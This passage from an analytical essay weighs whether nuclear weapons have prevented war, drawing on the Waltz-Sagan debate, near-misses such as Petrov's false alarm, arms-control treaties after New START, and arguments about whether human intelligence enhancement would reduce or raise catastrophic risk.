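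Values are fixed in these games, but in life they can change, and the payoffs change with them. If leaders come to regard a weapon as too horrible to use, being the only side that has it is worth less to them, and the arms race may turn into a stag hunt, in which both sides will hold back if they trust each other to do so. Weapons can also change values. People who live with a weapon for generations may come to admire it, or to see their neighbours as natural enemies, much as the descendants of plough farmers came to believe that women belong in the home.

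The conclusion that a new weapon leaves both states worse off depends on giving two armed states a payoff of 1 each. If fear of the weapon prevented wars that would otherwise have happened, they might get 3.5 each, and both would be better off than before anyone discovered it. Researchers still disagree about which figure is closer to the truth for nuclear weapons.

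## Nuclear weapons since 1945: the historical record

No country has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. In the 81 years since, no two major powers have fought a full-scale war, unless one counts Korea, where Chinese and American troops fought from 1950 to 1953. This could mean the weapons made everyone safer, or that the world has been lucky.

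### Waltz's case for the bomb

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known defence of nuclear weapons in a 1981 paper, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better*. Before 1945, a leader who started a war could hope to win quickly, and might lose only a province if it went badly. A leader who attacks a nuclear power could lose every large city in their own country within a day. Waltz thought even reckless rulers understand this and act more cautiously as a result.

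Suppose e is the chance that a war turns nuclear and C is what a nuclear war would cost the attacker. Ignoring the ordinary costs of fighting, starting a war pays only if:

gain > e × C

If the prize is worth 10 and a nuclear war would mean a loss of 10,000, attacking is worthwhile only if e is below 0.1 per cent. The victim therefore needs only a small arsenal that can survive an attack. Leaders need to want their country to survive, but they don't need to be kind or wise. If Waltz is right, a dangerous tool can improve a social equilibrium without improving anyone's values.

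His side can point to China. Good Authority, a political science site, recounts that both superpowers considered attacking China to stop Mao Zedong from getting the bomb, because they thought him aggressive and fanatical. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and its foreign policy arguably became less disruptive afterwards. But in 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island, although the Soviet Union had far more nuclear weapons.

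John Mueller, another political scientist, argued in 1988 that the bomb was largely irrelevant because the leaders of the main powers had just lived through the Second World War and needed no further reason to avoid a third. But memories of the First World War hadn't prevented the second, so memory alone may not be enough to prevent another.

### Sagan on accidents

Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz for years, objected that the control Waltz's theory assigns to governments belongs to military organisations, which have their own routines, rivalries and interests. Waltz expected states to protect their weapons from surprise attack because they obviously should. Sagan replied that the American navy at first gave missile submarines a low priority, and that civilians had to push for them.

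He also found that safety measures can cause accidents. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. This triggered alarms at other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring rang the signal for pilots to take off. Believing that war had begun, the pilots ran to planes armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

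A more serious incident took place two days later. The Soviet Union had sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each carrying one torpedo with a nuclear warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. American ships found one of them, B-59, and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface, not knowing about the nuclear torpedo. Washington had told Moscow what the charges would mean, but the submarine's officers later said they were never told. The submarine's batteries were almost flat, the temperature on board had risen above 45°C and men were fainting from the bad air.

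Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, decided that war might already have started and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped to calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Some other Soviet veterans doubted Orlov's story. In 1997, Arkhipov placed the worst moment after the submarine surfaced, when American planes flew low overhead and fired close by. In each account, the exhausted crew had a nuclear weapon and good reason to think they were under attack.

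The second well-documented case was a false alarm. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Relations were unusually bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He thought the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system, so he reported a malfunction before he could be sure. Ground radar later detected no missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust.

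Invented numbers can illustrate Petrov's reasoning. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is one in 10,000, and the system gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. An alarm then has about a 9 per cent chance of being real. In a tense month, when the chance of attack is one in 1,000 a night, the same alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being real, which is enough to justify striking in some versions of Schelling's surprise-attack model. If only one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually show that few, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. Petrov used his own judgement to make this last adjustment, which the computer could not make.

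Popular accounts often exaggerate both stories. Petrov couldn't launch anything, and Soviet commanders might well have waited for radar confirmation even if he had confirmed the attack. Nobody knows whether Savitsky would have fired. Supporters of Waltz can argue that the system worked, since frightened men in terrible conditions still held back. Supporters of Sagan would answer that this restraint depended on who was on duty. Savitsky and Petrov presumably both wanted to protect their country, but a false belief held for a few minutes could have led either of them to help destroy it.

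### Counting wars between nuclear states

Researchers have tried to settle the argument with data on pairs of states. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found that the odds of war fall steeply when both states have nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars become more likely when only one does. The first result supports Waltz, but the second suggests that periods when weapons spread unevenly are dangerous.

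Bell and Miller (2015) noted in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* that earlier work had implied that pairs of nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. Using different statistical methods, they found that such pairs were not significantly less likely to do so. Such an extreme estimate usually means that the data contain hardly any relevant wars. If no nuclear pair in a dataset ever fights, a standard statistical model fits better the closer its estimate of their risk is to zero, so the result depends on when the software stops calculating.

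There is little data on wars between nuclear states. The nine nuclear states now form 36 pairs, which have existed for a combined total of about 1,500 years, counting Israel from 1967 and India and Pakistan from 1998. Many of these pairs, such as Britain and France, had no serious reason to fight. Suppose similar pairs without the bomb would fight once in every 1,000 years. They would have fought 1.5 wars on average over the same total, and nuclear states have fought one, between India and Pakistan in 1999. The chance of seeing one war or none would be 56 per cent if the bomb had no effect, and the chance of seeing at least one would still be 14 per cent if it prevented nine wars in ten. Bell and Miller's result is therefore weak evidence that nuclear weapons don't prevent wars, although it is a good reason to ignore the 2.7 million.

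Studies of smaller conflicts have more cases, but they disagree. *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) examined international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states were more restrained about using violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, though not more war, when only one side had nuclear weapons. They think this is because states take on wider interests once they have them.

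*Does the bomb really embolden*, a re-analysis of Bell and Miller's work, found that this effect was less robust than they had claimed. They had pooled every pair of states, but according to the re-analysis, these pairs may be too different to compare. Bolivia and Nepal, for instance, have no reason to fight regardless of what weapons they have.

### Could the long peace be chance?

Even without nuclear weapons, 81 years may not be a surprisingly long time between great wars. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied wars over the past 2,000 years and found no clear trend in the gaps between the largest ones. War deaths also have a "fat tail", meaning a few enormous wars account for much of the total. The average from a short period is therefore usually too low, because the period probably missed the worst wars. After correcting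 for this, Cirillo and Taleb found that the true average was considerably higher than the recorded one. In a section of the survey *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo wrote that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion about the largest wars. Suppose a war on the scale of the world wars has a 2 per cent chance of starting each year, or about one every fifty years. The chance of avoiding one for 81 years is then:

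0.98⁸¹ ≈ 0.19

That is about one chance in five. At this rate, the peace would have to last until the 2090s before the chance fell below 5 per cent, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The answer changes if smaller wars between major powers count. By a common count there were about eight between 1815 and 1945, including the Crimean War and the Franco-Prussian War, which works out to a chance of roughly 6 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of 81 years without one would be less than 1 per cent, and the chance of the 73 years since the Korean War would be about 1 per cent. Wars tend to cluster, so these odds are too precise, but they suggest that something has reduced fighting between major powers. They don't show that the bomb was responsible, because the world since 1945 has also had American alliances, more trade, fewer empires and the United Nations.

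In his 2019 book *Only the Dead*, Braumoeller also found that states started conflicts less often after the Cold War ended. The main powers had nuclear weapons before and after it ended, so those weapons can't easily explain the decline.

### Small wars and the fear of a large one

Nuclear weapons might also prevent large wars while encouraging small ones. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox and usually trace the idea to a 1965 essay by Glenn Snyder. If both sides know that neither will start a nuclear war, either can raid the other's territory and expect only limited escalation.

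The inequality behind Waltz's argument explains this too. If the prize is worth 10 and a nuclear war means a loss of 10,000, a full invasion with a 5 per cent chance of turning nuclear carries an expected loss of 500, far more than the prize is worth. Seizing a few mountain posts, with a 0.05 per cent chance, carries an expected loss of only 5, so it looks worthwhile. Waltz and Snyder therefore disagree less about how leaders reason than about how many wars leaders will consider safe.

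Trager (2024) models the argument formally in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*. When one side has a strong incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, conventional war becomes much less likely, because any fighting could set off a nuclear attack. Putting missiles in submarines, the usual remedy for surprise attacks, makes nuclear war less likely in a crisis, but it may also make it safer to start a conventional war.

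Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think earlier studies gave mixed results because they left out indirect conflicts, in which a state fights its rival through a third party. When they included these conflicts, they found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to be involved in them. The superpowers never fought each other openly, but they armed opposite sides in wars that killed millions of people in Vietnam and Afghanistan. People in those countries benefited much less from the peace between the major powers.

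India and Pakistan are the clearest case of direct conflict between nuclear-armed states. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year, Pakistani soldiers had secretly occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India drove most of them out in the Kargil War but ordered its air force not to cross the line. By the usual count, the war killed about 1,000 soldiers. Nuclear weapons may have encouraged Pakistan to start the war and probably discouraged India from widening it.

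In later crises the fighting went further. In 2019 India bombed a target inside Pakistan proper after a suicide attack on Indian police. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles at sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. Over the next three days the two countries fought with aircraft, missiles and drones. India struck air bases deep inside Pakistan before the two sides agreed to a ceasefire. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists the conflict among the reasons nuclear risks have grown.

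Supporters of Waltz can reply that India and Pakistan fought two large wars, in 1965 and 1971, before either had tested a bomb, and that the second split Pakistan in two. The two countries have fought no comparable war since 1998. But each crisis that ends safely may persuade both governments that they can go a little further in the next one. They might be right about the risk, or they might be learning the wrong lesson from a few lucky results.

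Ukraine is a less direct test because it has no nuclear weapons. In the 1990s it gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for promises to respect its borders that Russia later broke. Since the full-scale invasion in February 2022, Russia's arsenal has helped keep American and European troops out of the war. NATO's arsenals have probably also discouraged Russia from bombing the Polish railways that carry weapons to Ukraine. In that sense nuclear weapons have kept the war from spreading, but they have also made it safer for Russia to fight. AsiaOne's *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (2026) reported that the war was continuing in November 2026.

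Russia's nuclear weapons haven't forced Ukraine to give in. Ukrainian troops entered the Russian region of Kursk in 2024, and Ukrainian drones damaged some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers in 2025. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although American officials had feared in late 2022 that it might use them if its army collapsed in southern Ukraine.

### How treaties changed the game

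During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, translate and decode. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline, so that a leader could explain an accident before the other side treated it as an attack.

The same year, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. It still allowed underground tests, so it did more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race. A 1972 treaty limited missile shields, which can make a first strike more tempting, but the United States left it in 2002.

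The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, limits the number of states with the bomb. Five countries could keep their weapons but promised to work towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire any and to accept inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The inspections help reassure each country about its neighbours. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and in 2026 nine have them. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American allies also relied on American protection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

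Arms reductions later brought the number of nuclear warheads in the world down from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now. A few hundred well-protected warheads are probably enough to deter an attack, so the cuts may have done more to limit the damage from a war than to prevent one. They also gave each side practice at inspecting the other, which made their promises to each other easier to believe.

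Much of this system has since weakened. The NPT's members review the treaty roughly every five years, and the 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The immediate obstacle was a dispute over Iran. The United States insisted on criticising Iran in the text, while Iran wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

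President Clinton signed a full ban on nuclear tests in 1996, but it has never taken effect, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* noted on the signing's thirtieth anniversary. Although 179 countries have ratified the treaty, it cannot take effect until several others do. The largest nuclear powers have voluntarily avoided testing since the 1990s, but Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that the current American government's approach has put even this restraint in doubt.

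### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and let each inspect the other's bases. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

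Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that Donald Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. Six days after the treaty ended, the Russian foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. The American government wanted a new treaty that included China and also covered Russia's shorter-range weapons. China refused to negotiate, arguing that the two largest arsenals should shrink first. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Russia and the United States were holding no arms control talks.

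According to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026), the United States was pressing China in October to agree that each country could visit the other's nuclear sites. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement set no limits on weapons (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

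The leaders' other remarks that day closely fit the definition of a social equilibrium. Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons. Trump said that a country needs only about ten, but that deep cuts would be hard for him. Neither proposed to cut first, and China is still building more.

In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, calls the summit a missed opportunity. He wants the three countries, along with Britain and France, to freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, makes a simpler proposal, that each of the three promise to stay below New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers as long as the other two do.

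| | Warheads | Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,748 (2023) | 659 (2022) |
| Russia | about 4,600 (2026) | 540 (2022) |
| China | more than 600 (2026) | about 492 (2025) |

The three countries' totals of missiles and bombers are much closer than their warhead totals, and each is already under 700, so no country would have to give up any missiles or bombers. Satellites can count both without inspectors on the ground. The promise would work like the conditional strategy in a repeated arms race. Its main weakness, which Lewis accepts, is that it wouldn't limit warheads. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told the Senate that if America expanded its deployed arsenal, Russia might be able to add warheads to its existing missiles faster.

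Other plans could make nuclear forces larger or less stable. Perry World House lists Golden Dome, an American missile shield that Trump announced in 2025, and France's plan to enlarge its arsenal. China is on course to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to Lewis. These governments mostly describe their plans as defensive, but their rivals have little reason to be reassured by that.

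### Learning from one history

Whether nuclear weapons made the world better off depends on how much war they prevented and how likely they were to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that without them there would have been a 2 per cent chance each year of a war as deadly as the Second World War, which killed about 70 million people. This is equivalent to 1.4 million expected deaths a year. Suppose also, generously, that nuclear weapons removed this danger entirely. Even then, they would save lives on average only if the risk of nuclear war were very low.

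| Deaths in a nuclear war | Highest yearly risk at which the weapons save lives | Chance of no nuclear war in 81 years at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 0.28% | 80% |
| 2 billion | 0.07% | 94% |
| 5 billion | 0.028% | 98% |

The highest figure comes from a 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues, who estimated that smoke from a war between the United States and Russia could ruin harvests and starve more than 5 billion people. Some researchers think the study overestimates how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere.

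The record can't show whether the true risk was this low. If the yearly risk were 1 per cent, far above every figure in the table, the chance of getting through 81 years without a nuclear war would still be 44 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it would be 8 per cent. Historians also can't test whether the Soviet Union would have invaded Western Europe if nuclear weapons had not existed.

The record is also hard to interpret because only survivors can study it. If nuclear war killed everyone, every historian would look back on a past without one, however high the risk had been. A real nuclear war would probably leave many survivors, so the problem is less severe. Without any correction, 81 years without a nuclear war favours a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent over one of 3 per cent by about 11 to 1. One way of correcting for this effect reduces the ratio to about 6 to 1 if a nuclear war would have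 left half as many people to study the record, and to about 2 to 1 if it would have left a tenth as many. Philosophers disagree about whether to make this correction at all.

Near-uses are more informative because there have been more of them. A 2014 report from Chatham House, a British research institute, listed 13 between 1962 and 2002. If a nuclear war would kill 2 billion people, the break-even risk of 0.07 per cent a year adds up to just under 6 per cent over 81 years, or less than half of 1 per cent for each of the 13 incidents. If there was even a 6 per cent chance that Savitsky would fire his torpedo and that a nuclear war on this scale would follow, the risk from the B-59 incident alone exceeded the break-even total for all 81 years.

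## Whether more intelligent people would handle dangerous tools better

The outcomes of the near-disasters of 1962 and 1983 depended partly on how well a few officers reasoned under pressure. A less thoughtful officer than Petrov might have reported the false alarm as a real attack. This suggests that more intelligent people would handle dangerous weapons more safely. But exceptionally intelligent people also designed those weapons, and a world with more such people would probably develop the next ones sooner.

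### Persson and Savulescu's argument

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warned that enhancing intelligence would speed up science and so give more people the means to cause mass destruction. Their first premise is that it is much easier to harm people than to help them to the same extent. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they defend this premise with the example of driving. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save that many, because the people must already be in danger and the driver must be able to rescue them.

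They also compare a life to a house of cards, because it depends on a great many conditions and removing any one of them is enough to kill a person. They think the same is true of life on Earth. A superpower could end it permanently with nuclear weapons, but nobody can guarantee that it will continue, since stopping one madman doesn't prevent a later one, or an asteroid, from destroying it.

Their other main premise is that a large population will always include a few people who want to cause a catastrophe. Suppose building a certain weapon takes an IQ of 160, four standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, about 260,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people could build it. If one person in a million would want to use the weapon, whatever their intelligence, there is about a 23 per cent chance that somebody is both able and willing. If everyone's IQ rose by 15 points, about 11 million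 people could build it, and about 11 of them would want to use it. To cancel the effect, enhancement would also have to make such motives about 43 times rarer. Genetic variants that raise intelligence seem to reduce antisocial behaviour slightly, but by far less than that.

The embryo selection that clinics now offer would barely change these numbers. If 2 per cent of a generation gained seven IQ points each, the number of people in that generation with an IQ above 160 would rise by roughly a tenth.

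The philosopher John Harris, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, read Persson and Savulescu as saying that people should put cognitive enhancement on hold until moral enhancement is perfected. They replied that they had called scientific progress worse only "in one respect", and that developing moral enhancement would require more science. They had been less careful in parts of their 2008 paper, once calling the growth of knowledge "instrumentally bad for us on the whole". They later speculated that technological progress became harmful overall once people could destroy all life on Earth, and will remain so until people can handle that power responsibly.

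Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, and Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, make the related objection that holding back cognitive enhancement could delay research that might make people more moral.

The journalist Ronald Bailey doubts that more capable societies are more dangerous. In *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, he points out that England's murder rate has fallen about 40-fold since 1300, that Americans gained about 22 IQ points between 1932 and 2002, and that wars between countries became rarer after the 1950s. These figures are good evidence against the idea that cleverer people are more violent from day to day. They are much weaker evidence about a rare act by a few people, which is what worries Persson and Savulescu. The Second World War and the invention of nuclear weapons also happened during the 70 years in which Americans gained those IQ points.

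### The same premise, the opposite conclusion

In the first of his two essays on extinction risk, from November 2025, tsvibt starts from nearly the same premise and reaches the opposite conclusion. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, what to do next and how to care for the wound. Piling up nuclear material until it melts down is also much easier than building a working reactor. He argues that good outcomes benefit most from extra intelligence because they take more understanding.

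The bell curve of IQ scores gives him some support. Suppose devising a defence against the weapon is harder than building it and takes an IQ of 175, five standard deviations above average.

| | Today | If everyone gained 15 points | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to build the weapon (IQ 160) | 260,000 | 11 million | 43-fold |
| People able to devise the defence (IQ 175) | 2,350 | 260,000 | 110-fold |

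The number of people able to do the harder task grows by a larger factor, because the curve falls more steeply further from the average. But the table doesn't show whether attackers or defenders would win. There would be far more potential attackers than before, and one successful attacker may be enough for a disaster. However, only one person needs to think of the defence, because everyone else can copy it.

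tsvibt adds that people who want to do harm can usually try again after a failure, as Aum Shinrikyo did. People who want a good outcome sometimes get only one attempt. A country can't run its government a hundred times to see which constitution works best. Where trial and error is impossible, people have to get things right by thinking ahead, and he expects intelligence to help most with that.

He also expects more intelligent researchers to recognise danger sooner. Someone who has understood exponential growth since childhood may worry about the first thousand cases of a new disease, while others wait for the numbers to look large. He accepts that clever people can fool themselves when their careers depend on it, but thinks this is harder when a danger is close and concrete.

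Recognising a danger may not be enough to prevent it, though. In June 1945, a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago warned in the Franck Report that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would lead to an arms race. They were largely right, but other people made the decision to use the bomb.

### Ideas and legwork

Much of the disagreement is about what limits the development of weapons and of safety measures. Persson and Savulescu's argument depends on weapons being limited mainly by scientific knowledge, so that faster science brings them sooner, while tsvibt's depends on safety being limited mainly by ideas.

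Suppose a weapon and the defence against it would each take ten years to develop. The weapon needs eight years of thinking and two of building, while the defence needs two years of thinking and eight of persuading, manufacturing and distributing. If enhancement doubles the speed of thinking alone, the weapon arrives after six years and the defence after nine, so the world is exposed for three years. If the time each spends on thinking and on other work is swapped, the defence arrives three years before the weapon.

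Defending against smallpox took practical work more than new ideas. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, but the disease survived until a World Health Organization programme reached every country between 1967 and 1977. Persson and Savulescu observe that somebody releasing the virus in the world's major airports could start a pandemic much faster than it took to eradicate the disease. More geniuses in 1900 would not have helped much with the eradication, because people already had the main idea. AI alignment is at the other extreme if tsvibt is right that nobody knows how to do it with any amount of resources.

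How much intelligence would help an attacker also depends on the weapon. A terrorist with an IQ of 190 would still need scarce material to build a nuclear bomb. Biological weapons are more worrying in this respect, because they may need much less equipment.

In March 2026, a commenter on *New cause area*, a post about intelligence amplification on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that failing to carry out good ideas holds the world back more than a shortage of them. If so, raising average intelligence would do more good than adding a few geniuses. tsvibt replied that the world lacks both, and that working out how to put existing ideas into practice also takes ideas.

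His second essay, from January 2026, uses the point about bottlenecks against his own programme. He lists every reason he can think of that amplification might increase the danger from AI, and warns that he doesn't believe all of them. One is that extra intelligence would speed up theoretical AI research more than most activities, because that research depends on very difficult ideas. Regulating the research depends more on legwork, since somebody has to explain the danger to legislators, who need time to absorb it and are repeatedly interrupted by other business. Most of the people who need persuading are already adults and would get little or no enhancement.

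Research could therefore advance faster than regulation, and tsvibt thinks this might happen suddenly once researchers could reliably evade the rules. Safety research might also gain less than research that makes AI more powerful. He describes safety research as harder to divide among many people and more dependent on patience and a willingness to find flaws in one's own ideas. In his view, it would benefit mainly from a few extraordinary thinkers, whereas many fairly clever people could speed up work on making AI more powerful.

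The effect of enhancement also depends on who gets it. If only a few people do, a reckless minority could use it to escape everyone else's control. If it is cheap and widely available, tsvibt argues in the first essay, the majority who want to restrain dangerous behaviour also become more capable. This is a reasonable hope for crimes that police can investigate afterwards, but less reasonable for a weapon that needs to work only once.

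### The reversal test

Some people may oppose raising intelligence only because they are attached to the way things are. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call this status quo bias, an irrational preference for something because it is the current state. In one study they describe, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60 per cent wanted to keep it and 6 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable kind. Of those with the less reliable kind, 58 per cent wanted to keep it and 6 per cent preferred the reliable service.

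The reversal test checks for status quo bias. Someone who thinks raising intelligence would make the world worse should ask whether lowering it would make the world better. If she thinks that would be bad too, she must think the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. That would be quite a coincidence, so she needs to explain why it would be true.

There is sometimes a good reason to leave a human trait as it is. Making everybody four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people's present heights. Bostrom and Ord accept that this could justify leaving height alone, but they don't think any similar reason applies to intelligence.

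tsvibt applies the test to extinction in three lines. Making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk. The present level is unlikely to be the best one. So raising intelligence would probably reduce the risk. He calls this a proof and then admits that it isn't one.

The three lines leave out a possible explanation. If people became less intelligent tomorrow, less able people would be in charge of the existing nuclear weapons. If people became more intelligent, they would invent new weapons. Both changes could therefore be dangerous without any coincidence, because people have already built most of the weapons their present abilities allow.

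tsvibt gives a different explanation in the second essay, which is his worry that a fast rise in intelligence could outrun institutions adapted to people as they are. A tax office copes with fraud partly because most fraudsters are not much cleverer than its inspectors. If the cleverest tenth of taxpayers gained 40 IQ points within a few years, the office would probably lose control before it could recruit and train inspectors to match them.

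Bostrom and Ord answered a milder version of this objection by arguing that the problems of a transition come only once, while the benefits last. Schools, for example, could rewrite their lessons, as they often do anyway. That is a good answer about schools, but not about a transition that could cause a catastrophe, because there might be nobody left to enjoy the benefits.

Bostrom and Ord offer a second thought experiment, the double reversal test, which they think deals with both transition costs and risk. A poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and people use a permanent gene therapy to restore their intelligence. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its original level. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the same rise would have been good even if there had never been any poison.

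Banning leaded petrol also raised children's intelligence, and few people fear that this made the next generation more dangerous. A 2022 study by Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that childhood exposure to leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of the average American alive in 2015 by about 2.6 points. But the gain from the ban was small and took decades, and lead also damages self-control, so children who avoided it gained self-control as well as intelligence.

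The reversal tests are therefore a good argument for small, slow increases in intelligence, but a much weaker one for the gains of 30 or 50 points that tsvibt wants. Bostrom and Ord concede that their test is less conclusive for very large changes. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) goes further, arguing that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they missed a way for defenders of the status quo to meet its challenge.

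### Strength without self-control

The suddenly strong three-year-old in tsvibt's example is dangerous because her self-control hasn't grown with her strength. She could badly injure someone during her next tantrum, but wouldn't do much damage if she also had an adult's self-control. Raising adults' IQ might be dangerous in a similar way, because it would increase what they can do without necessarily making them wiser.

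Research on patience gives a rough idea of how lopsided the change might be. In 2008 Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray combined 24 studies in which people chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. More intelligent people were more willing to wait, with a correlation of about 0.23. If intelligence itself causes the patience, raising intelligence by two standard deviations would raise patience by about half a standard deviation. The child would get some extra self-control, but much less than she would need to handle her extra strength.

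The analogy is too pessimistic in one way, because intelligence can help a person learn good judgement, whereas strong arms don't help a child learn to control her temper. In the first essay, tsvibt describes judgement and wisdom as difficult mental tasks that would benefit from more brainpower.

Even so, very intelligent people can reach opposite judgements about the same weapon. Around 1950 John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal. In 1955 Albert Einstein signed a manifesto urging governments to settle disputes peacefully, because nuclear war might end the human race. Yudkowsky and Soares use these two men as the standard for their enhanced researchers.

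A commenter on the second essay raised the broader possibility that the ability to notice and act on the most important problems has little to do with intelligence. The commenter estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and said that almost none of them were trying to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, citing the mathematician Terence Tao as an example of someone who wasn't. Ten years earlier they might never have thought about the risk, but the commenter found that excuse less convincing by 2026. Another participant pointed out that the 11 million figure assumes a worldwide average IQ of 100. Other assumptions gave estimates from about one million to several million.

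The small number of people working on the problem is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 10,000 people work on it and a tenth of them have IQs above 145. About one in 11,000 people with IQs that high would then work on it, compared with about one in 900,000 of everyone else, a difference of about 80 times. Employers' preference for clever applicants could explain some of that gap, but the example shows that an activity can be rare among intelligent people and still be far more common among them than among others.

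In reply, tsvibt guessed that this kind of competence requires high intelligence and other, as yet unidentified, traits. People with those traits would achieve much more with a higher IQ, while people without them could only partly compensate by working very hard. If he is right, raising everyone's IQ would help mainly through the few people who already have the other traits, and many others would become more capable without getting better at choosing what to work on.

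### Experiments on cooperation

Economists have tested part of this question in the laboratory. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave students a reasoning test, sorted them into groups with higher and lower scores, and had each group play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They didn't tell the students how they had sorted them. A player's points in each round depended on both choices:

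| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 48 | 12 |
| **Player defects** | 50 | 25 |

After each round, the same two players had a 75 per cent chance of continuing together. Otherwise each got a new anonymous partner. A player who defected against a cooperative partner gained 2 points in that round, but would lose 23 points in every later round if the partner then defected for the rest of the match. With an average of three more rounds, the expected loss was 69 points.

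The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates in the first few matches. By the end, the higher-scoring group cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time and the lower-scoring group about 40 per cent. When the experimenters asked afterwards whether players had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, the two groups gave similar answers. The groups therefore seem to have differed in what they learned from playing rather than in how much they cared about their partners.

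The lower-scoring players defected more often just after both players had cooperated, giving up a profitable arrangement to gain 2 points. Proto and colleagues compare this to goal neglect, in which a person knows and can state a rule but fails to apply it at the right moment.

The gap mostly disappeared when the chance of another round fell to 50 per cent. Both groups then cooperated at similarly low rates, except in one session of higher-scoring players. Cooperating was riskier in this shorter game. If each partner either always defects or cooperates until somebody defects, starting with cooperation is worthwhile when at least 16 per cent of partners are the cooperative kind in the longer game, and at least 38 per cent in the shorter one. The more intelligent players did better mainly where cooperation was fairly safe, and they didn't cooperate unconditionally.

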